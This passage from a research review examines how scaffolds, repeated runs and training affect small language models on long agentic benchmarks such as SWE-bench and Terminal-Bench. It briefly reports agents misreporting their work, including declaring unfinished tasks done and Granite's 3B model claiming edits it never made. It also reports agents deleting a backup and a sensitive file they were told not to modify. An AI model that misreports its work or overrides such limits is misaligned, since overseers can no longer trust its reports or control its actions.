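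These differences help explain why scaffolds can remove many errors without completing many more tasks. Software can easily recognise format errors, wrong arguments and exact repetitions, but a weak plan or an unjustified claim of success often looks like normal work. Once the simpler errors are gone, more runs continue long enough to fail in these less visible ways.

### Larger models have some of the same problems

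Wang and colleagues' HORIZON benchmark tests which of these failures also affect larger models. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs from agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, across web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. They lengthened the tasks in stages and compared GPT-5-mini with Claude 4 Sonnet at each stage.

Both models' success rates eventually fell sharply in all four areas as tasks got longer, but the length at which this happened varied a lot. For web and robotics agents, the drop came after only small increases in length, while database and operating-system agents could handle larger increases. In robotics, an agent could reliably move a single block but fail completely when the task needed three moves in a row. In the web, database and operating-system tasks, the difference between the two models mostly disappeared once success became rare.

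Part of the fall comes from the way the researchers lengthened the web and robotics tasks, which was to join several independent tasks together. Success falls as tasks are added even if the agent never forgets anything, and METR would not count the combination as one long task. The operating-system and database tasks are better evidence because the researchers lengthened them by adding necessary steps within the same job.

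The researchers then used a language model to classify the failures. Planning errors, forgotten instructions and limited memory accounted for a substantial share, and planning errors often came early and damaged everything that followed. In one example, a database agent deleted the backup before it had finished moving the data, so it could not recover when the move failed. In another, an agent was told not to modify sensitive system files and later wrote a script that deleted one.

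The classifications are reasonably reliable but not exact. On 40 failed runs, the model's classifications closely matched one human expert's, with an agreement score of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Two experts agreed less closely, at 0.61. Many runs contained several kinds of failure, so it is often unclear which one made the run fail.

Poor plans, forgotten constraints and accumulated mistakes are therefore not limited to small models, so when a small model fails in one of these ways, that does not by itself show that a larger model would have succeeded. McClendon and colleagues argue that small models make many more mechanical errors than larger ones, such as passing wrong arguments and losing login details. HORIZON cannot test that directly because it has no separate category for malformed calls and includes no small open models.

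Newer models have since replaced all the large ones tested in HORIZON, and may not break down until tasks are much longer. Wang and colleagues expect that larger models alone will not solve the problem, and recommend scaffolds that check plans during a run and bring old instructions back to the model's attention. Their experiments identify failures that such a scaffold would need to address, but they did not build or test one.

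## Do repeated attempts help small models repair real software?

Fixing a bug in a software project can take dozens of steps, but tests can check the fix. If repeated attempts help small models fix such bugs, the length of a task alone can't explain why repeated attempts help less on other tasks.

### What a repair run involves

SWE-bench Verified, the most common benchmark for this work, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent receives a bug report or feature request and a copy of the project from before the developers resolved that request or bug. In a typical run, the agent searches for the relevant code, writes a script that reproduces the fault, edits the code, runs the script and the project's existing tests, and submits its change.

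In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used a large model to produce example runs for training smaller ones. Most runs took 20 to 60 turns when the model could run code, and typically 10 to 30 when it could only read and edit files. The final change is often small, so much of the work is finding the right lines. Across 16,550 similar problems that Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) assembled in *SWE-World*, the average fix edits 19 lines in one or two files.

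Two groups of tests score the submitted change. The first group fails on the original code and must pass after the repair. The second group already passes and must keep passing, to check that the repair broke nothing else. The attempt counts as a failure if any test in either group fails.

The agent cannot use the first group of tests, because they encode what a correct fix does, and somebody with a new bug would not have them. If a scaffold used them to choose among ten attempts, its score would be pass@10, the chance that at least one attempt is right. For best@10, the scaffold has to choose using only what a user would have, such as the bug report, the records of the runs, the project's existing tests and any tests the agent wrote.

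Running code during a repair helps, though a small model can do a lot without it. Ludwig and colleagues' 32B agent solved 62.2% of the problems when it could run code and 57.7% when it could only read and edit files. The large open model MiniMax-M2.5 gained more, from 69.5% without running code to 80.2% with it. The small agent had trained on 300,000 runs without code execution and only 13,000 with it, which may explain its smaller gain.

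### Choosing one run out of many

Voting is as hard for repairs as for other programs, because correct solutions rarely match each other. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds that whole runs are too long and varied to compare by majority vote or by the model's confidence. It proposes an agent that inspects the finished runs and combines them into one solution.

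A scaffold can also run tests. The project's existing tests show whether a change broke something, but usually not whether it fixed the reported fault. The agent can write a script to test for the fault, but the script may be wrong or incomplete. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* that when they relied on tests and scripts alone, choosing among eight candidate changes gave worse results than choosing among fewer. They suspect that some bad changes passed incomplete scripts. When a trained model ranked the changes that passed, results kept improving up to eight candidates.

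Other verifiers predict the outcome without running any code. In a common design, a model reads the record of an attempt and the resulting change, then answers whether the repair succeeded. The change's score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), based on the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The scaffold submits the change with the highest score. This avoids installing each project and its dependencies, but the record of a long, plausible attempt can mislead the verifier.

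Sun and colleagues trained a 32B verifier to write a predicted test report before giving a pass-or-fail verdict. They query it three times for each candidate and average the verdicts.

### What the extra runs add

With this verifier and eight runs per problem, the score of Sun and colleagues' agent, a trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rose from 55.0% to 68.2%. With two other verifiers, which scored the same runs by the yes-or-no method, the agent reached only 59.4% and 59.6%.

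The 68.2% is probably not a fair best@8 score. According to the paper, the verifier's inputs include the developers' own fix and the hidden tests, including when it chooses among runs. A user with a new bug would have neither. Even with this help, the verifier's verdict matched the real tests only about 75% of the time. The developers' fix may also have helped the runs themselves, because it was given to another model that predicted the output of the agent's commands.

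*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same verifier with a different 32B agent. Eight runs raised the agent's score from 61.4% to 70.8%, close to its pass@8 of 76.2%. The paper also lists the test cases among the verifier's inputs, so this result has the same weakness. The gains of 4.4 and 4.6 points with the other two verifiers are a better guide to what a user could expect.

Ludwig and colleagues found gains of a similar size. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, made 32 runs per problem, and compared four open verifiers.

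| Model | One run | 32 runs, weakest verifier | 32 runs, best verifier | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.0% | 52.9% | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| 14B | 57.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 78.4% |
| 32B | 60.1% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 79.8% |

The 7B model gained up to 7.9 points and the 32B model up to 4.5. A perfect verifier would have added 26 and 20 points, so even the best real verifier achieved less than a third of the possible gain. According to Ludwig and colleagues, the gap between best@k and pass@k keeps growing with more runs.

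Extra runs narrowed the gap between the 7B and 32B models from 10.1 points to 6.7. But the 7B model needed 32 runs to match the 14B model's result from one. If their runs are about equally long, that takes roughly 16 times as much computation. Someone whose graphics card can hold the 14B model would do better to use it.

Repeated runs also leave many problems unsolved. The 7B model solved only 76% of problems at least once in 32 runs. If it had a 50% chance of solving each problem, it would have solved nearly all of them. Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran two large models 3 to 12 times on each of thousands of training problems. The models solved most problems either every time or never, and extra runs can only help with problems that a model solves some of the time.

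Ma and colleagues had already reported a gain for a 32B model in early 2025. Their scaffold finds the relevant files, locates the fault and writes a change, in that fixed order. Trained verifiers prune the candidates after each of the first two steps, and tests and another verifier select the final change. With a budget of eight, the score rose from 37.6% to 46.0%. On a sample of 100 problems, a larger budget helped at the four easier difficulty levels but slightly reduced success at the hardest.

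Specialised training helped much more than extra runs. With the scaffold that Ludwig and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified before their training and about 60% after it. Choosing among 32 runs added at most 4.5 percentage points.

Longer runs can also help. Song and colleagues raised the limit from 25 turns to 150 and saw large gains, which levelled off after about 125 turns. They also found that early in reinforcement learning, about a fifth of runs reached a limit without submitting anything, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests. About 24% of the unsubmitted changes were correct. A scaffold can recover these successes by submitting whatever change exists when the budget runs out. The desktop agents described earlier made the opposite mistake and declared unfinished tasks complete.

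### Reusing earlier runs

Independent runs often repeat the same searches and mistakes. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SWE-Replay*, try to avoid this by starting some runs partway through earlier ones. The first run starts from scratch, and each later run has a 50% chance of doing so. Otherwise, the scaffold does the following:

1. It discards earlier runs whose changes broke existing tests.
2. It groups the remaining steps by which files the agent had already opened, and favours groups that few runs reached.
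3. Within a group, it favours steps where the model wrote more paragraphs of reasoning, since these are likely to be important decisions.
4. It restores the project to its state before the chosen step, has the model choose a new action, and continues from there.

In one case, the bug report pointed to message.py. The independent runs kept editing that file and failed, while a branched run found and fixed the fault in utils.py.

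Ding and Zhang tested the method with Devstral Small 2, an open model from Mistral. They filtered the changes with existing tests, then chose one by majority vote.

| Benchmark and scaffold | Runs per problem | All runs from scratch | Some runs branched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 10 | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent | 10 | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, mini-SWE-agent | 5 | 28.7% | 29.0% |
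| SWE-bench Multilingual, mini-SWE-agent | 10 | 31.0% | 38.0% |

These figures measure the gain from adding branching to repeated runs, not the gain from repeated runs over a single run. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in several programming languages, branching solved only about two more of the 731 problems. It helped much more on SWE-bench Multilingual, but the reason for the difference is unclear. Branching also reduced costs by 3% to 12%. Ten independent runs on SWE-bench Verified had cost about $1.50 per problem.

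Having a language model score the steps worked less well. On a sample of 50 problems, branching from steps chosen this way solved 54%, compared with 56% for random steps and 60% for Ding and Zhang's rules. These differences are only one to three problems, but the scoring doubled the total cost. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which a model writes criteria for the task, scores unfinished coding runs against them, and continues the best ones.

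A scaffold can also reuse earlier attempts by summarising them. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) describes giving later attempts short notes on what worked and what failed in earlier ones. A similar method for coding agents summarises each run's main hypotheses, progress and failures, then compares the summaries in small groups to pick the best run, or gives them to new runs. This method raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 46.9% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

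Small models may benefit less from summaries than Claude Opus 4.5, a large proprietary model. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong solutions in the context mislead small reasoning models, so a summary of a failed run could pass that run's mistakes on to the next. Branching keeps later mistakes out of the next run by removing everything after the chosen step, but mistakes made before that step remain.

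### Are the gains smaller than in contests?

Repeated runs remove a smaller share of a model's failures on software repair than on contest mathematics. In the MATH-500 experiments by Liu and colleagues, search with a 7B reward model removed about half of Qwen2.5 7B's failures. On SWE-bench Verified, 32 runs with the best verifier removed 16% of the 7B agent's failures and 11% of the 32B agent's. This comparison is rough because the search methods and budgets differ.

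Much of the shortfall comes from choosing the wrong run. With a perfect verifier to choose among 32 runs, both repair agents would have failed about half as often, a gain similar to that on MATH-500. Brown and colleagues found the same difficulty in choosing the right run on contest mathematics when no good check was available.

It is less clear whether the gains shrink as tasks get longer. With a perfect check, making eight attempts instead of one raises the success rate by 10 points on a task the model solves 90% of the time, by 65 points at 25%, and by less than one point at 0.1%. As tasks get longer, a model may go from solving them nearly always, to sometimes, to almost never. If so, the gain from extra attempts should grow at first and then shrink.

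Results for larger models fit the first part of this pattern. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, that checks its own parallel runs.

| Benchmark | Candidates per problem | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 1.1 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 3 | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 3 | 2.4 points |
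| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 9.2 points |
| DeepSWE | 5 | 9.9 points |

DeepSWE tests long software tasks, and the model solved only 24.6% of them with one run, which left plenty of room to improve. The larger gain is partly due to this test using more candidates. Still, it shows that gains are not always smaller on longer tasks.

Small models' drop on Ma and colleagues' hardest problems fits the second part of the pattern, in which the model almost never succeeds. But those problems were harder in general, not necessarily longer. None of these experiments lengthened a repair while keeping the difficulty of each step the same.

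### Contamination and saturation

The fixes for SWE-bench Verified are public, so models may have been trained on some of them. This would inflate single-run scores, but it could raise or lower the gain from extra runs. A well-memorized fix will probably appear on the first run, leaving less to gain, while a vaguely memorized one may appear in a few of 32 runs, which would raise pass@32.

Agents can also find the answer during a run if their copy of the project includes its later history. To prevent this, Song and colleagues blocked two commands that display the history, and Ludwig and colleagues deleted all later changes from the copy. Ludwig and colleagues could not determine whether many rival agents had similar protection. Comparisons within one paper, where every run has the same protection, are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

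Scores are much lower on other repair benchmarks. Ludwig and colleagues' 7B agent fell from 52.7% on SWE-bench Verified to 29.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and their 32B agent fell from 62.2% to 44.1%. Both agents were trained only on Python, which could explain the drop without contamination. Either way, a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified is a poor guide to how well it repairs software in other languages.

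Saturation is a bigger problem for comparing leading models than for measuring what extra runs add to small ones. MiniMax-M2.5 had passed 80% by early 2026, which leaves leading models little room to improve, but the small agents discussed here still fail on more than a third of the problems in a single run.

### Is "short" the right word?

In these experiments, repeated runs added about 3 to 8 points on repairs that often take dozens of steps, even without the verifier that had the answers in its input. The sceptical claim that extra test-time compute helps small models mainly on short problems with checkable answers is therefore too strict about length, if "short" means few steps. But many of these repairs change only a few lines, so the results are weaker evidence about building a whole system or running a business for a month.

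A failed repair run is also easy to undo, and simulation may sometimes give other agents the same advantage. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), a model predicts how the environment would respond, so the agent can try several runs without changing the real environment. The scaffold selects the run with the best predicted outcome. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 64.0% with one simulated run to 78.7% with sixteen.

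It would be more accurate to say that scaffolding mainly helps small models on checkable problems where the model sometimes succeeds and a failed attempt is easy to undo. Checking matters because small repair agents lose most of the possible gain when they fail to choose the right run. Length still matters indirectly, because more steps give a model more chances to fail and leave the verifier a longer record to judge.

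## How far behind larger models are small ones on long tasks?

Scaffolding can raise a small model's score but still leave it far behind a larger one. In 2026, the best small models complete about half of the tasks on a standard test of command-line work, while the best large ones complete nearly nine in ten. There seem to be no published results for current small models on tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

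### Scores on command-line tasks

Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, in areas such as software engineering, system administration, security and machine learning. People wrote and checked the tasks, and a program tests the result of each run. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that the top score on the latest version, 2.1, was 87.4% in October 2026, and that the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored 28.8%. It does not say which scaffold or token budget produced the top score.

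Small models near the upper size limit do much better. The table shows Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores from *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), a blog post last updated in April.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 27B | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 51.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | 42.9% |
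| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 40.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B | 4B | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5.1B | 18.7% |

Qwen3.6-27B beat a model almost fifteen times its size that Alibaba, the developer of both, had released about two months earlier. A compressed copy of Qwen3.6-27B takes up 16.8 GB and fits on one consumer graphics card. But the scores come from the benchmark's leaderboard, and a compressed copy may do worse.

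The blog doesn't specify the scaffold or the token budget. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, on version 2.1 with a simple scaffold based on mini-SWE-agent. It completed 43.6% of the tasks, nearly 16 points below the blog's figure. They kept the benchmark's normal time limits and used one H200, a data-centre GPU.

The change of version, the scaffold and the speed of the machines may each explain part of the difference. Ivison and colleagues found that software installed more slowly on their own servers than on a commercial service, so more runs timed out. Runs would probably time out more often on a home computer, although someone using a model outside a benchmark can wait longer.

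Qwen3.6-27B is 28 to 44 points behind the best large systems. Small differences between laboratories' results mean little here, because scores for the same model can vary. Qwen3.5-9B scored 49.4% in Ivison and colleagues' tests on TBLite, an easier set of 100 command-line tasks, and 43.1% when Suvarna and colleagues ran it with a scaffold from the same project.

### How much of the gap comes from unreliability?

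A model can fail a task because it never finds a solution or because it finds one only occasionally. To tell these cases apart, Suvarna and colleagues ran three open models 32 times on every task. The two small ones were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Ivison and colleagues had trained for command-line work. The third, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active.

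On TBLite, Tmax-9B was 17.7 points behind GLM-5.2 with one attempt, but 8 points behind when any success in 32 attempts counted. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B solved 31.5% of the tasks with one attempt and 61.8% at least once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 solved 62.3% with one attempt.

The small model needs 32 attempts and a perfect verifier to match one attempt by the larger GLM-5.2. If the attempts are equally long, those 32 take about seven times as much computation as GLM-5.2's one, because GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion parameters for each token. The small model's main advantage is its much lower memory requirement.

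As in software repair, much of the possible gain disappears when a model has to choose among its own runs. The table shows the results of having different models choose from the same 32 runs by Qwen3.5-9B.

| Who chose the run | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect verifier | 85.0% | 56.2% |

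Small models were worse than larger ones at both producing solutions and recognising them. On a Terminal-Bench task called mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. All the models judging the attempts worked from written logs and could not run tests on the finished files, so a scaffold that lets them run tests might narrow the gap in recognising solutions.

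The small models also overestimated their chances before they started. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B predicted a success rate 41 points higher than its actual one, compared with 24 points for Tmax-9B and 15 for GLM-5.2. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on one task that it failed in all 32 attempts. If a scaffold relies on a small model to judge when to call in a larger one, that judgment will therefore often be wrong.

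On command-line tasks, small models seem to have mostly the same weaknesses as larger ones, but to a greater degree. Common faults in all three models included repeating steps, ignoring part of the instructions and checking the result inadequately, and the small models showed each fault more often. HORIZON had found similar failures in large models but did not test small models.

### Longer tasks

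METR's time horizons cover longer work than Terminal-Bench. In the newest estimates, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR notes that its human times are for somebody new to the project, and that a person who already knew the code would often be faster.

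METR does not appear to have measured any current small model. The closest estimates are for two older Qwen models with 72 billion parameters, about twice the size limit for a small model. With a budget of 2 million tokens per run, METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 minutes for Qwen2-72B and about 5 minutes for Qwen2.5-72B.

Qwen2.5-72B came out in September 2024, so comparing its 5-minute horizon with 27 hours would greatly exaggerate the effect of size. OpenAI's o1-preview, released the same month, had a horizon of 22 minutes, about four times as long. GPT-4o's horizon was also about four times that of Qwen2-72B, which came out a month after GPT-4o. These ratios are rough, because the plausible range for Qwen2.5-72B runs from 2 to 11 minutes and METR spent only about a day adapting its scaffold to each Qwen model.

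The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, combines results from many benchmarks into one score and allows a very rough estimate of newer small models' horizons. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in February 2026, scores 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 142.0 and OpenAI's o3 at 147.3. METR measured horizons of just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about an hour and a half for o3.

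If the index predicted horizons equally well for models of all sizes, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's horizon would be around an hour or a little more. The true figure could easily be lower, because compounding errors hurt small models more than one would expect from their scores on short questions. Newer small models such as Qwen3.6-27B may do better, but even a two-hour horizon would be a small fraction of 27 hours.

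Other tests of hard agent work also leave out small models. *TerminalWorld* (2026) tested leading models on tasks taken from real command-line use, all with the Terminus-2 scaffold. Their success rates ranged from 49.0% to 62.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. Newer models have since replaced them, but the results show that 2026 tests beyond the most familiar benchmarks can still be hard for large models.

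The evidence is thinnest for long work that is also hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks requiring judgement that METR added to its November report. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the best large models do badly on such work, the gap between large and small models may be narrow because both fail.

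### What training adds

Agent training has raised small models' scores on multi-step tasks far more than most of the scaffolds described earlier have. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded agent runs. They tested the model with two scaffolds before and after training, and reported the better result for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | After training |
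|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| GAIA (127 questions) | 9.7% | 23.6% |
| MedAgentBench | 6.8% | 47.8% |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal | 9.3% | 44.0% |
| BFCL-Parity (tool calls) | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (short programming exercises) | 28.9% | 32.4% |

The trained model, OpenThinkerAgent-32B, improved least on the short programming exercises and much more on the benchmarks that require an agent to find information, use tools and act on the results. Raoof and colleagues had not used the last five benchmarks while developing their method, so the gains probably don't come only from tuning to particular tests.

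In trials with an 8B model, changing only the source of the training tasks shifted the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 30 points. Keeping longer agent runs, with more turns, also produced better training data. Runs from the best-performing large models were not always the best to train on.

Ivison and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on 13,565 generated command-line tasks, with rewards based on the results. Each attempt was limited to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls. The table shows scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the team's own scaffold.

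| Base model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.6% | 43.9% |

The training raised the 4B model above the untrained 9B model but did not measurably improve the 27B model. Ivison and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to how much Alibaba had already improved Qwen3.6. The 27B model scored well above OpenThinkerAgent-32B without further training by an academic team, so a developer's training before release may matter more than anything outsiders add later.

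Training can also teach a model to use the same scaffold better. Giving the original Qwen3.5-9B a command line raised its score on the AIME 2024 and 2025 contests from 67.5% to only 72.2%. After training, it scored 93.3% with the same scaffold. The trained model had learned how to use the command line for geometry problems, which the original model had not.

Some of the gain comes from the model more reliably solving tasks it could already solve occasionally. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests on TBLite, training raised the 9B model's single-attempt success rate from 42.0% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 85% to 84%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, training also raised the share solved at least once, from 56.2% to 61.8%.

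This kind of training is expensive for an individual but cheap for a company. Ivison and colleagues used eight servers with H100 GPUs for one or two days, and estimate that a commercial service would have charged about $3,150 more to run the practice environments. They have published the finished models, so others can use them without repeating the training. The training can also work without a stronger model to write the practice tasks. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on 3,100 tasks it had generated itself, its score still rose from 20.5% to 27.3%.

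In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) tried to find the smallest model that could repair software. Chai trained models from scratch on 1.76 million recorded sessions of coding agents, about 63 billion tokens, without first training them on general text. The models then attempted SWE-bench Verified tasks with four tools, a context of about 32,000 tokens and at most 100 turns.

A model with 905 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, solved 34 of 91 tasks. One with 341 million solved 23, and one with 22.8 million solved 3. In one of its successes, the smallest model made 25 tool calls to fix a bug in a data library, although the bug report had already suggested the fix.

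Chai chose the 91 tasks because at least three models had solved each of them in an earlier experiment. They are an easier subset, so scores on them are not comparable with scores on the full benchmark. The recorded sessions also presumably came from much larger models, so the small ones could imitate good work even though no larger model guided them during training. Still, the untrained Qwen3-8B, which has about nine times as many parameters as Chai's largest model, often lost track of its task in AppWorld after a few failed calls. Keeping a tool loop going seems to depend heavily on practice and does not require a very large model.

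A small model can also do a narrow part of a long task for a larger one. In *Terminus-4B*, Microsoft researchers Garg, Nitin and Huang trained Qwen3-4B to run commands for a leading model and report back. The main agent used up to about 30% fewer tokens than when it ran every command itself, because long logs and test results no longer filled its context. Its success on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall. The small model often matched or beat a leading model at this job.

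Terminus-4B supports Belcak and colleagues' case for small specialist models. But the large model still decided what to do, so this isn't evidence that a 4B model can manage a long task alone.

### Does the same scaffold help large models more?

Scaffolding widens the gap if it helps large models more than small ones. In one of the few direct comparisons, Suvarna and colleagues ran two 9B models and GLM-5.2 on TBLite with four scaffolds, three times each, and gave every model a 256,000-token context.

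| Scaffold | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 | Gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 43.0% | 57.7% | 75.8% | 18.1 points |
| vanillux2agent | 43.1% | 55.1% | 79.7% | 24.6 points |
| OpenHands | 25.0% | 49.5% | 72.8% | 23.3 points |
| Terminus-2 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 84.2% | 37.1 points |

mini-SWE-agent is the simplest of the four. Replacing it with Terminus-2 raised GLM-5.2's score by 8.4 points and lowered Tmax-9B's by 10.6, so the gap between them doubled. Terminus-2 requires the model to send keystrokes to a live terminal in a particular format, which small models often get wrong. It also summarises the history when the context is nearly full.

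OpenHands, which offers separate tools for editing files and tracking tasks, lowered all three scores. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by 18 points and GLM-5.2's by only 3. The results for vanillux2agent, which Ivison's team built to tolerate small models' formatting errors, are harder to interpret because the paper reports two scores for GLM-5.2 with it, 79.7% in this comparison and 72.8% in its main experiment.

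On these tasks, the more demanding scaffolds favoured the large model. This may not hold generally, because the comparison included only one large model and repeated runs differed by a few points. A leaderboard that runs every model with Terminus-2 will probably make small models look weaker than a simpler scaffold would. When each model uses its best scaffold, the gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 is 26.5 points.

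The pattern has exceptions. GAVEL, which checks household plans against a list of rules, raised the scores of small models and large hosted ones by similar amounts. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared three approaches to 729 office-software tasks: writing commands in a terminal, calling a set of prepared tools, and clicking through web pages. The terminal worked best for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, as it had for leading models, but performance with smaller models dropped by different amounts across the three approaches.

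In a wider comparison of scaffolds, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on the same benchmarks with more than one scaffold and records the cost. The benchmark and the money spent together accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

All 18 models behind that result were leading models when they came out, so they differed much less from each other than a 4B model differs from GPT-5. That result therefore does not mean that a scaffold matters more than a model's size. The choice of model would probably matter more in a sample that included small models. Many of the scaffolds also appeared on only one benchmark, which makes it harder to tell a good scaffold from an easy test.

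On GAIA, switching from a general scaffold to one built for research questions helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that let models debug their own programs made all of them more accurate and cheaper to run. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, but they say they cannot show this with their data. They suspect it partly because a large developer can train a model inside its own scaffold and then adjust the scaffold to suit the model. Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, on a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce scientific results.

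METR found no such advantage on its time-horizon tasks. It compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop using Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex scaffold with Triframe using GPT-5. Before each step, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

METR recalculated the results many times on random samples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were effectively tied. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, a difference that favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Quadrupling the token limit for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

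These findings are compatible with large scaffold effects elsewhere. METR compared good scaffolds with each other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured changes from one general scaffold that may have suited some models badly. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for work with a person who checks in occasionally. GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply.

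Switching a strong model from one competent scaffold to another may therefore improve its results little on long software tasks. A bad choice of scaffold can hurt a small model more, since an awkward format can make it fail many tasks it would otherwise complete.

### The gap in months

A model's lag is the number of months between the best models reaching a level and that model reaching it. Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The gap on its index is about 8 points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

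In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the large open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag is longer on cybersecurity tasks, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the best open model, at the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier.

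Most leading open models are far too large for a consumer GPU. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Small models are further behind on long tasks, but the evidence on how much further is patchy.

| Model | Measured against | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open models, 2026 | Best closed models | Epoch's index | 4 months on average |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | o3 and o4-mini | Epoch's index | at least 10 months |
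| Granite 4.2 8B | GPT-4.1 | Couch's code-restructuring job | about 14 to 17 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 | METR's time horizon | 18 months |

The estimate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could be several months off in either direction, because its index score is uncertain by several points. The Granite figure depends on ten runs of one simple job, and an earlier large model might have done it as well as GPT-4.1. Only the METR comparison uses a range of long tasks, but it involves an old model that was not small.

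A lag on a general index may also understate the gap on agent tasks. Epoch's scores for the hosted versions of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B differ by 1.2 points, which amounts to little more than a month of progress at the pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the larger model scored 52.5% and the smaller one 40.5%.

Small models are nonetheless improving quickly. When Couch first set the code-restructuring job in December 2025, no model that ran comfortably on a laptop could do it. By April 2026, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B each succeeded in nine of ten runs, and by September Granite 4.2 8B succeeded in eight. Granite's 3B version never called an editing tool, yet it reported making the change in most runs.

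## What did the 2026 tests of small models on software vulnerabilities show?

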